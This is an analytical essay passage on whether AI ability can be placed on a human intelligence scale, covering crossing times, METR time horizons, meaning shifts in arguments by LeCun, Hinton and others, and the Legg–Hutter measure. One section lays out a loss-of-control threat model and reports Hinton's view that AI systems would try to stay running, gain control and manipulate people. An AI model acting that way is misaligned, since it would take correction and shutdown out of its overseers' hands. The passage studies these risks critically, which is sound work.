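Self-driving cars also gave reason to think that a program's level might be an average of very uneven abilities. A self-driving car had faster reflexes than any person and never got lost, but it coped badly with ice or with animals running into the road. On this account, its strengths and weaknesses averaged out to a score in the human range, though it was never "at human level" in any particular ability. Alexander still found it surprising that such averages landed in the human range so often. One of his readers, alexsloat, had a good answer. People only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, which rules out adding up spreadsheets and charming voters.

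That explanation still holds up. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a similar claim about current AI, and adds that AI can show both superhuman insight and errors few people would make within a single field.

Alexander's last explanation drops the idea that the human range is narrow. He invents a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project gained 4 points a year, it would reach the chimpanzee's score after 5 years, the village idiot's after 12 and a half, the average person's after 25 and Einstein's after 50. Most of that time is spent within the human range, as it was in chess. But Alexander chose these scores because they would produce this result. If Einstein's score were 110, the project would pass him two and a half years after it passed the average person, and the chart would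 be right.

### Ratios and differences

Alexander uses the encephalization quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body, as a possible measure of intelligence across species. He gives mice 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5, but says he does not know whether to compare these numbers by subtracting or dividing them.

| Gap | Difference | Ratio | Time at one unit a year | Time if the score doubles every year |
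|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimpanzee | 2 | 5 | 2 years | 2.3 years |
| Chimpanzee to human | 5 | 3 | 5 years | 1.6 years |

The chimpanzee is much closer to the mouse than to us if we subtract one measurement from another, but closer to us if we divide. A machine that improved by a fixed amount each year would therefore spend longer between chimpanzee and human, while one that improved by a fixed proportion would spend longer between mouse and chimpanzee. So people who agree on every measurement can still disagree about which gap is larger. The chart has no numbers, and it includes no argument for the spacing of its labels, which determines which gap looks larger.

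The quotient would not be much help even if everyone agreed how to use it. Another of Alexander's readers puts dolphins at about 4, well above chimpanzees, and few people would rank them that high without further evidence. The quotient also gives one number to a whole species, so it cannot place Einstein. Alexander tries raw brain size to compare individuals. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, against 275 to 500 for chimpanzees. He judges the gap between the largest and smallest human brains to be about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his own figures, the gap among humans is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550. But Einstein's brain weighed 1,230 grams, a little less than the average for a man, so a scale based on brain size would put many other men above him.

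### Crossing times up to 2026

AI has since crossed parts of the human range much faster than it did in chess, for example in competition mathematics. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from school contests for *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). The best language model they tested solved 6.9% of them. They also gave 20 of the problems to a few people. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 (40%), and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 (90%). Google's Minerva passed the student's percentage in 2022, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist's in 2024.

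Two years is quick, but the student was doing a doctorate in computer science and was hardly an ordinary adult. The medallist's only mistakes were arithmetic slips, so the test was too easy to measure the medallist's full ability. The Olympiad itself is much harder, and AI systems reached its silver-medal standard in 2024 and its gold-medal standard in 2025.

In research mathematics it is difficult to say when the crossing began. Most adults have never proved a new theorem, so an ordinary person scores zero on this ability, as does a mouse, and every program scored zero for decades. One possible starting point is 1996, when a theorem-proving program settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The crossing then took 30 years, up to November 2026, when Claude helped to produce the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Another is December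 2023, when Google DeepMind reported that a system built around a language model had found new results in combinatorics, in which case the crossing took three years. The 1996 program could do little except search through algebraic steps, which is a reason to prefer the later date if the question is about language models. If the question is about AI in general, the earlier date is equally reasonable.

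The usual measure of AI progress in software is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that it rose from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

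A time horizon describes the length of the tasks, not which people a model can beat. METR (2026) explains that its comparison group was skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. Someone who has never programmed would fail tasks of any length. So the figures support the claim that models went from nearly useless to matching good professionals on checkable software tasks in about four years. They do not measure how far a good professional is from an ordinary adult, or from the best programmer alive.

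Progress has been slower on tasks whose answers a computer can't check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Engineers can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no comparable way to grade its choice of research direction.

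Even within a single job, AI improves faster at some tasks than at others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

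AI took about two decades to learn to drive. In 2004 no driverless car got beyond the first 8 miles of a desert race organised by the American military's research agency. In 2025 the driverless-taxi company Waymo reported that its cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Those cities had been mapped in detail, and most rarely see ice.

### What crossing times can show

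Mathematics and software look like victories for Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and chess and driving look like victories for Grace. But a crossing time depends on how wide the range is and also on how fast the developers are moving:

time to cross = width of the human range ÷ speed of progress

Language models took two years to go from student to medallist level in contest mathematics. This may be because the gap between those levels is small, or because companies spent far more on computing and training data than anyone ever spent on chess. Only the time has been observed, and it fits either explanation. But spending on AI rose enormously in this period, so it is at least part of the reason.

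Working out the width from a separate measurement of the speed would require a scale of AI ability on which every unit stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no such scale exists. An extra 10% on a benchmark may be a trivial gain or a large one. A given difference in Elo points always corresponds to the same chance of winning, but only in contests between players, so a gain of 200 points in chess has no equivalent in physics.

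METR's time horizons have the same problem as the encephalization quotient, in that the comparison depends on the unit chosen. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. Measured in hours, as Lewis notes, AI progressed more between those two releases than in its whole earlier history, by 7 hours compared with 5. Measured in doublings, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was about 1.3, compared with about 9 for the rise from GPT-3.5's 30 seconds to 5 hours. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but a more precise estimate would not settle which unit to use.

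The order of the labels implies that AI will reach the level of a mouse before that of a human. This prediction can be tested without a unit of intelligence, and it has failed. Bostrom described mouse-level AI as something that can get around a cluttered environment as well as a mouse can, and he placed it many years before anything like a human mind. Language models wrote essays and passed professional exams without ever being able to do what a mouse does. A defender could reply that a chatbot isn't the kind of machine the chart is about, and that a machine with the full range of abilities might still pass through the animal levels in order. That would save the prediction, but the chart would then not apply to the systems that have improved.

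### A teaching aid

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, complained that a single line cannot represent a model such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could write computer code and letters in Japanese but produced 401 words when asked for exactly 269. In the comments, several readers defended the charts as a way of teaching people that AI will not stop at the human level. One agreed that a single line describes current models badly, but expected AI to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, the unevenness would matter only briefly. Another reader tried the 269-word task on o3, an OpenAI model, and reported that it succeeded.

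The warning is sound wherever the mouse is placed on the scale. Chess programs kept improving long after they had beaten every human player, and there is no obvious reason the best human should be the limit in other fields. The pace of progress has also surprised people who study it professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative. Someone who wants to warn a government that AI could go from assisting experts to outperforming them within a few years can cite progress in software and mathematics without relying on the scale.

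The chart adds an order of events to that warning, and the order can mislead readers. They may conclude from it that machines must match simple minds before brilliant ones. If they then see a model fail to count tangled loops, they may decide that expert work is safe for decades. A mathematician who reasoned this way in 2026 would have been wrong within months.

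## Which arguments about AI depend on a change of meaning?

Like the inference from tangled loops to expert work, several well-known arguments about AI change the meaning of a word partway through. The five set out in numbered steps below each use "intelligent", "general" or "human" in more than one sense. Rewording an argument so that the word keeps one meaning shows how much of the conclusion still follows. In some cases, much of it does.

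### Failing what a child can do

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and is now one of the best-known critics of language models. In a 2026 interview reported by DCNews' *Modelele actuale de AI „nu sunt inteligente*, LeCun stood a pen on its tip. Even a small child knows that it will fall when he lets go, he said, but nobody can tell in which direction. A language model would offer a single prediction, probably a wrong one. LeCun used the pen to illustrate a wider view that these models store knowledge but are not particularly intelligent. Taken as an argument by itself, it needs an extra premise:

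1. A small child knows that the pen will fall and that nobody can predict which way.
2. A language model does not know this.
3. Anything intelligent can do what a small child can do.
4. Language models are therefore not intelligent.

Premise 2 is doubtful if the question is asked in words, since a current chatbot will answer that the pen will fall in an unpredictable direction. It is more plausible for a program that has to predict the next few seconds of a video. But there are other things that children can do and models can't, so the argument depends on premise 3.

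Premise 3 would rule out most adults. Preschoolers did better than adults at spotting an unusual rule, and pigeons did better than people at the Monty Hall problem, but nobody concluded that the adults lacked intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that our optical illusions would look ridiculous to any creature that did not share them, and that a dolphin could blame us for being unable to communicate by echolocation. The premise would also rule out infants, who fail nearly every task that a four-year-old finds easy, and apes, which cannot spell.

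The premise sounds reasonable because it is roughly true of healthy adults. If a neighbour could no longer count four mugs on a table, we would worry about the rest of their mind. "Intelligent" in premise 3 therefore means "having the usual human abilities", while in the conclusion it means "able to think well about anything".

Gary Marcus made a more technical version of the argument in 2018, using pictures altered so slightly that people notice no difference but a program mislabels them. He took such mistakes as evidence that the program's grasp of a concept was superficial. A year later, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that programs were responding consistently to patterns in the pictures that people cannot see. The mistakes were therefore evidence that the programs sorted pictures differently from people rather than guessing at random. They are still a problem for an engineer who needs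 a program to see what a driver sees.

The argument works if it is limited to the ability that failed. If a model cannot do X, nobody should rely on it for work that needs X. One consistent failure also refutes the claim that the model can do everything a child can, or that it meets a definition of AGI that requires every typical human ability.

Some failures justify a broader conclusion because their cause affects many tasks. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a school problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The kiwis' size doesn't affect the answer, 190. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. That is a reason to doubt the method behind those models' correct answers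 to ordinary problems too. Newer models may not have this weakness, so anyone using the argument today would need to test them.

### Passing an expert's exam

Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake with exams. When Leopold Aschenbrenner likened GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, part of the evidence was its exam results:

1. GPT-4 did well on exams that American high school students take.
2. Students who do well on those exams are smart high-schoolers.
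3. GPT-4 is therefore about as intelligent as a smart high-schooler.

The same steps lead from passing the bar exam, which American lawyers must generally pass to practise, to having a lawyer's intelligence. They also lead from answering doctoral questions to having the "PhD-level intelligence" that people now routinely attribute to AI.

Premise 2 is true of students because of everything else they have in common. A law graduate taking the bar exam usually has three years of law school and more than twenty years of ordinary human experience. The graduate can follow an upset client's story, remember what the client agreed to two days earlier, and notice that a signature is missing. Examiners don't test these abilities because almost every candidate has them, just as the written part of a driving test doesn't check eyesight. An examiner can't assume that a machine has any of these abilities.

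Examiners also assume that candidates have not memorised thousands of books or large parts of the internet. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. Suppose that 60 of an exam's 100 questions were in a model's training data. If the model answers those 60 and half of the other 40 correctly, it scores 80, but it would score only 50 on an entirely new exam. A student could also memorise old questions, but few could memorise enough to raise their score much.

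In premise 2, "intelligence" means the whole set of abilities that normally come with a good exam result, but the conclusion assigns that set to a system for which only the exam result is known. The argument does support a narrower conclusion, that a model that passes a newly written bar exam can answer that kind of legal question about as well as a new lawyer. This is useful to anyone with a legal question, but it doesn't establish "human-level intelligence".

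Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has made a more specific claim about one ability and one comparison group, that ChatGPT is "a better diagnostician than most doctors in the world". This could be true, but benchmark cases are not enough to show it, because a doctor often has to work out which questions to ask before there is a case to solve. Researchers would have to compare ChatGPT with doctors on real patients over time.

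The *Nature* article by Chen and colleagues makes a better case than a single exam can, because it combines evidence from many fields. By late 2026, exams were no longer the best evidence that AI could do expert work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and software tasks that take people a day or more were better evidence, because they are expert work themselves.

### Less intelligent than a cat

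LeCun has also compared AI with cats, at first by size. Language Log's *LLM vs. a cat?* quotes the calculation from February 2024. A cat's brain has about 800 million neurons with about 2,000 connections each, or 1.6 trillion connections. GPT-4 reportedly had eight parts with 220 billion parameters (numbers adjusted in training) each, or 1.76 trillion in total. LeCun reasoned that if the model was as big as a cat's brain but less clever, its design must lack something. But nobody has shown that a parameter does as much as a connection between neurons, so the similar totals may not make the model and the brain comparable in size.

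A second version came in May 2024, after a researcher leaving OpenAI had called for work on controlling AI much smarter than people. According to Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*, LeCun answered that we first need "the beginning of a hint of a design" for something smarter than a house cat. With the reasons LeCun gave later that year, the argument is:

1. Cats have a mental model of the physical world, lasting memory, some ability to reason and a capacity to plan.
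2. AI systems have none of these.
3. AI is therefore less intelligent than a cat.
4. There is therefore no urgent need to work out how to control AI that is smarter than people.

Premise 2 has aged badly for two of the four abilities.

| Ability | Cat | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the physical world | Judges a jump to an unfamiliar shelf | Claude beat people at judging distances after a movement, but failed nearly all of the tangled-loop problems and others like them |
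| Lasting memory | Remembers its home and owner | GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories; some assistants keep notes instead |
| Reasoning | Finds a way round a closed door | Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
| Planning | Stalks a bird | The best models complete some software tasks that take skilled people more than a day |

LeCun could reply that he meant reasoning and planning about physical action. In that case, "intelligent" in step 3 means "good at coping with the physical world", and the comparison is much more convincing. His recent statements are closer to this. In the 2026 interview, he accepted that language models are very good at programming, mathematics and writing, but said that no robot understands the physical world as well as a rat does. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at Davos that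 January, LeCun contrasted AI's success at the bar exam with the lack of household robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

The restricted claim, that no robot copes with an unfamiliar house as well as a cat does, was probably still true in late 2026. But it concerns hardware as well as understanding, because poor hands or slow motors can make a robot clumsy. Driverless taxis are a partial exception to LeCun's remark that AI systems "don't really deal with the real world".

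LeCun's proposed remedy is the world model, a program that chooses between possible actions by predicting their consequences. He left Meta in late 2025 to build such programs at a new company, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In a study released that October, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small model given suitable data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026). This supports LeCun's view that language models lack something other than size, but a better picture of the world is still some way from a robot that can clear a table. LeCun said in June that the new approach would not produce "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a year. He also allowed that improving language models might be another path, though a slow one (Observer's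 *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026)).

In IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), LeCun also argues from the amount of data. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second to the brain.

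text: 20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes

vision: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

Whether children learn from less data than language models depends on what counts as data. The familiar comparison counts words, and by that measure a language model needs at least 25,000 times as much data as a three-year-old. If we count bytes and include vision, a four-year-old has received at least as much data as the model. LeCun rounds both amounts to about 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

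Bytes are a poor measure of what anyone can learn, because a child staring at a wall for an hour receives 7 gigabytes and learns very little. Children blind from birth also learn to talk and reason without any of the 115 terabytes, although they explore the world by touch and movement. The conclusion is about training on text alone, but many current models also train on pictures.

Even if AI is far behind cats at coping with the physical world, step 4 does not follow. The abilities that would make an AI system hard to control include writing software, finding security flaws and deceiving people, none of which a cat can do. "Smarter than a house cat" and "smarter than us" refer to different abilities, so a system could be worse than a cat at the first set and dangerously good at the second.

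### Is any intelligence general?

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS* sets out his reasons and the public reply from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind. LeCun's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence.
2. Human intelligence is specialised. Compared with computers, for example, people are terrible at chess.
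3. Nothing specialised is general.
4. Human-level intelligence is therefore not general, and the term makes no sense.

Hassabis replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". The objection is fair because the argument changes the meaning of "general". In premise 1, the word means about as broad as a person's abilities, but premise 3 is true only if it means good at every possible task, which Hassabis calls universal.

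Hassabis's defence also depends on changes of meaning. He argued that brains are extremely general because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything that a computer can compute. But with unlimited time and memory, a home computer from 1982 could run a program that learned anything computable, and nobody would call that computer generally intelligent. Hassabis also marvelled that people had invented chess and the Boeing 747. Here "human" has changed from one person's brain, like that of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen in LeCun's example, to thousands of people building on one another's work.

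LeCun and three other researchers answered Hassabis in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling people general. An educated adult can already do many kinds of things (attained ability), and a person can learn to specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics (learning capacity). They reject both as grounds for the word "general". They argue that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people don't notice this because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

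People can learn only a tiny fraction of all possible rules. Ten yes-or-no facts can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ (a 309-digit number) possible rules for assigning "yes" or "no" to every combination. Almost all of these rules are patternless lists that nobody would ever need. No machine could learn more than a tiny fraction of them either, so being unable to learn them is a poor reason to call people specialised.

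The same problem affects the paper's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. This average gives as much weight to worlds without any regularity as to worlds like ours. For every possible world in which the sun keeps rising, the average includes others in which it stops rising tomorrow. The theorem rules out a method that is best at everything, but one method can still be better than another at the wide range of problems that actually occur.

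In place of AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which could learn to exceed people at any task they can do and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This definition is explicitly about learning capacity, which is an advantage over many definitions of AGI. But learning speed can be compared only on particular tasks. If one system learns chess faster and another learns plumbing faster, someone has to decide how much each task matters, and the paper leaves "utility" undefined. The standard also depends on people, since it requires exceeding them at everything they do.

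The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins "should not be the AI that folds our laundry". Its best example is AlphaFold, which made dramatic progress in predicting the shapes of proteins by concentrating on that one problem. The success of broad language models at mathematics and programming is evidence against the paper's claim. The paper allows that a broad system might match a specialist if it develops specialised parts, but almost any successful broad system could be described that way, which makes the claim hard to test.

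LeCun is right that no finite mind, human or artificial, can be good at every possible task, and Hassabis is right that people can learn an unusually wide variety of tasks. These claims are compatible, and neither settles whether AI can match people across that variety. The two men disagreed less about engineering than their quarrel suggested. At Davos a month later, both said that language models as they then stood would not reach human-level intelligence. Hassabis thought one or two more breakthroughs might be enough, while LeCun wanted a completely different approach.

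### Mothers, toddlers and gorillas

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, fears that people will lose control of AI. At a conference in August 2025, covered by Fortune (2025), Hinton said that the only model we have of a more intelligent thing being controlled by a less intelligent one is a mother and her baby. He also suggested that AI might manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a related comparison in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human lineage, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. Together the comparisons suggest this argument:

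1. Less intelligent beings hardly ever control more intelligent ones.
2. AI will become much more intelligent than people.
3. People will therefore probably lose control of AI.

"More intelligent" means something different in each comparison. An adult outwits a toddler through knowledge and experience, but is also bigger and controls the supply of sweets. Even a brilliant toddler does not control a dull babysitter. People and gorillas differ in the brains they inherit, but also in language and in what earlier generations have passed on. A commenter in the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* observes that a person raised by chimpanzees would have far less influence over the world despite having a human brain. Among adults, premise 1 is false, because presidents and company directors regularly give orders to people cleverer than themselves.

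"Control" also changes meaning. A baby can influence its mother, for example by getting her out of bed, but she has authority over it and decides where they live. Hinton's own later explanation, quoted by TechCentral.ie, implies the same distinction, since he said that we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants because "you can't fire your mother". A commenter in *Should we align AI with maternal instinct* gives cats as another example, since they have persuaded a more intelligent species to feed them. But the owner can also have the cat neutered or give it away, and most people who want humans to control AI would not be satisfied with a cat's position.

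The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole comparison in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment, and that people owe their power to technology more than to biology. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep becoming more capable. They describe two steps by which this could end badly. First, AI's capability gives it power, and then that power leads to a loss of control. They would concentrate on preventing the first step. For example, developers could give a system access only to the files and tools it needs, monitor what it does, and make it stop automatically when it crosses a set limit.

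The distinction is useful, but capability still matters. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply from 2026, argues that intelligence is necessary but not sufficient for power. It credits the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the point that the most powerful people are not the cleverest, and adds that they hire clever people. An AI system could hire people too. Someone also had to invent the technology that made modern humans powerful.

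Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people working with AI. The reply objects that this is nearly true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team using it. In chess, for example, a person working with a computer could for some years beat a computer playing alone, but by about 2013, according to the reply, the person no longer added anything. A person on such a team also may not control it.

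The argument about risk does not need the word "intelligence". It can be restated in terms of specific abilities:

1. Some AI systems will be better than the people overseeing them, even with the help of other AI, at long-term planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. People will give these systems enough access to computers, money or staff to use those abilities.
3. Some of the systems will pursue aims that conflict with what people want.
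4. People will not notice and stop them in time.
5. People could therefore lose control of something important, perhaps permanently.

The restated argument's conclusion still follows from its premises, but each premise needs its own evidence. Someone who gave each of the four premises a 70% probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%, which is far from certain but much too high to ignore.

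For premise 1, the evidence differs between abilities. Models' success at long software tasks is good evidence of planning, at least where a computer can check the result. It is also relevant to hacking, which requires skill with code too. Persuasion is more disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They point out that in some tests of persuasion the participants lost nothing by being persuaded, and in others they lost only a £20 bonus, which went to charity. According to the critical reply, both predictions are already false or soon will be. Whether these predictions are right is a much better question than whether AI is "more intelligent", because researchers can test it.

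Premise 2 depends on what companies and governments choose to do, and a system's test scores cannot show whether it is true. The safeguards that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend would help most here, but customers who want an AI assistant to do more for them have a reason to give it more access.

Critics mostly attack premise 3. The psychologist Steven Pinker complains that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence" (Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*). LeCun also says that intelligence does not make something want to dominate. Both are right about this, but Hinton is concerned for a different reason. He expects a system with almost any goal to try to stay running and to gain more control, because both would help it reach that goal. This is a claim about planning rather than ambition, and researchers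 can check it by watching what AI systems do when someone tries to shut them down. A person could also give a system a harmful aim.

Whether premise 4 is true depends on the overseers as much as on the AI. A system that is only moderately good at hacking could cause great damage if nobody monitors it, while a much better one might achieve little under close monitoring.

None of the four premises requires AI to be better than people at everything. A system that cannot count the mugs in a picture could still satisfy all four, so such failures are not evidence of safety. A high score on a law exam is not evidence of danger either, unless the exam measures one of the abilities in premise 1.

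### A way to check an argument

The five cases suggest a short procedure for other arguments of this kind:

1. Replace "intelligent" with the ability that the evidence is about, such as answering legal questions or judging a jump.
2. Name the comparison class. "Human" may mean a toddler, a typical adult, a champion or a whole civilisation.
3. Write down the assumption that links the evidence to the conclusion, and ask whether it holds for machines as well as for people.
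4. Try the same argument on an adult, an infant or an animal. If it proves that adults are not intelligent, something is wrong with it.
5. State the conclusion in the same words as the evidence, and ask whether it still matters for the decision at hand.

Some claims need little rewording to avoid a change of meaning. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2025 that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse at applying what they have learned to new problems. This ability is clear and stays the same throughout the claim. "People" is vague, but researchers could test the claim by teaching adults and a model the same new skill and then giving both unfamiliar problems. Sutskever may be wrong about the models of late 2026, but that would be a mistake about the models, not about the meaning of a word.

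## Can a single number rank humans, animals and machines?

Naming a specific ability fixed most of those arguments. But comparing a machine with a person on twenty abilities gives twenty answers, and governments, companies and newspapers usually want one. To get one, they have to add up the scores for each ability, and the total depends on how much each ability counts.

### A toddler, a crow and a language model

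Suppose a tester scores a toddler, a crow and a language model out of 10 on four abilities. These scores are invented.

| | Conversation | Making tools | Remembering hiding places | Learning by watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toddler | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Crow | 0 | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Language model | 10 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Each row is an ability profile, a list of separate scores with no total. One profile dominates another if it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. No profile dominates any other, since the model is best at conversation, the crow at tools and the toddler at learning by watching. To rank them, the tester has to give each ability a weight.

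| Weights, in the same order | Toddler | Crow | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10%, 10%, 20% | 5.0 | 1.9 | **6.5** |
| 10%, 40%, 40%, 10% | 4.5 | **6.2** | 2.3 |
| 25% each | **5.25** | 4.25 | 3.5 |

The first weights might suit someone who wants help with office work, and the second a biologist who studies how animals find food. The two sets of weights put the three in opposite orders. Even with equal weights, the ranking depends on how the tester divides up the abilities. If the tester split conversation into asking questions, answering them and telling stories, and each test-taker kept its conversation score on all three, the model would move from last place to first.

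A profile that dominates another ranks higher under any positive weights. When neither dominates, the ranking depends on the weights, because a tester can put either one ahead by giving nearly all the weight to something it scores higher on.

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel make this a general objection in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They reject the linear model of intelligence, the assumption that all minds can be ranked from less to more intelligent on one scale. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about as plausible, would give a very different figure. They conclude that any such total is arbitrary. That seems right for intelligence in general, but less so when the total serves a stated purpose. For example, an employer has a good reason to give conversation 60% of the weight if it takes up 60%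 of the job.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter tried to get the weights from mathematics instead of from human purposes. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they start from the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

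| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, which can be anything that receives information and chooses actions |
| μ | One environment, such as a game, which sends the agent observations and rewards |
| E | All the environments that a computer program could describe, with rewards that never add up to more than 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | The environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
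| 2^(−K(μ)) | The environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit |
| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

In one example environment, someone repeatedly tosses two coins, and the agent wins a dollar whenever it correctly guesses the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always one. If they are biased, an agent that learns will notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they want to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also reward this preference. When a test question asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the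 link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

The measure strongly favors simple environments. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent therefore gains more by improving its reward by 0.01 in the first than by going from total failure to perfection in the second. As *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones.

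The formula gives sensible results in some clear cases. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can do nothing else. A program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher.

People are harder to rank. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, and answer that it depends on how long the two have to learn the task. They prefer to define intelligence as fast learning. But V counts only rewards, so an agent that starts with the right strategy built in scores as well as one that learns it immediately. The formula therefore does not distinguish the ability to learn from ability already acquired. Legg and Hutter also do not know how people would score in complex environments, but suggest that a human might not do especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because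 so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

Nobody can settle the matter by calculation, because no program can compute K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) tried to approximate the score and acknowledged that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

### The reference machine

The length of the shortest program, K, depends on which computer runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing the machine alters K by a limited number of bits, whatever the environment. That difference is harmless for many purposes, but in this formula each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 20 bits changes the weight by a factor of about a million.

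Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine matters, eight years after Hutter had helped to write the definition. One of their examples works like a room with two buttons. An agent that presses the left button first gets the maximum reward for ever, and one that presses the right button first gets nothing. On a suitable reference machine, this room has such a short description that it receives 99.9% of the weight. Every agent that starts with the left button then scores above 0.999, including a program that only ever presses that button, and every agent that starts with the right button scores below 0.001.

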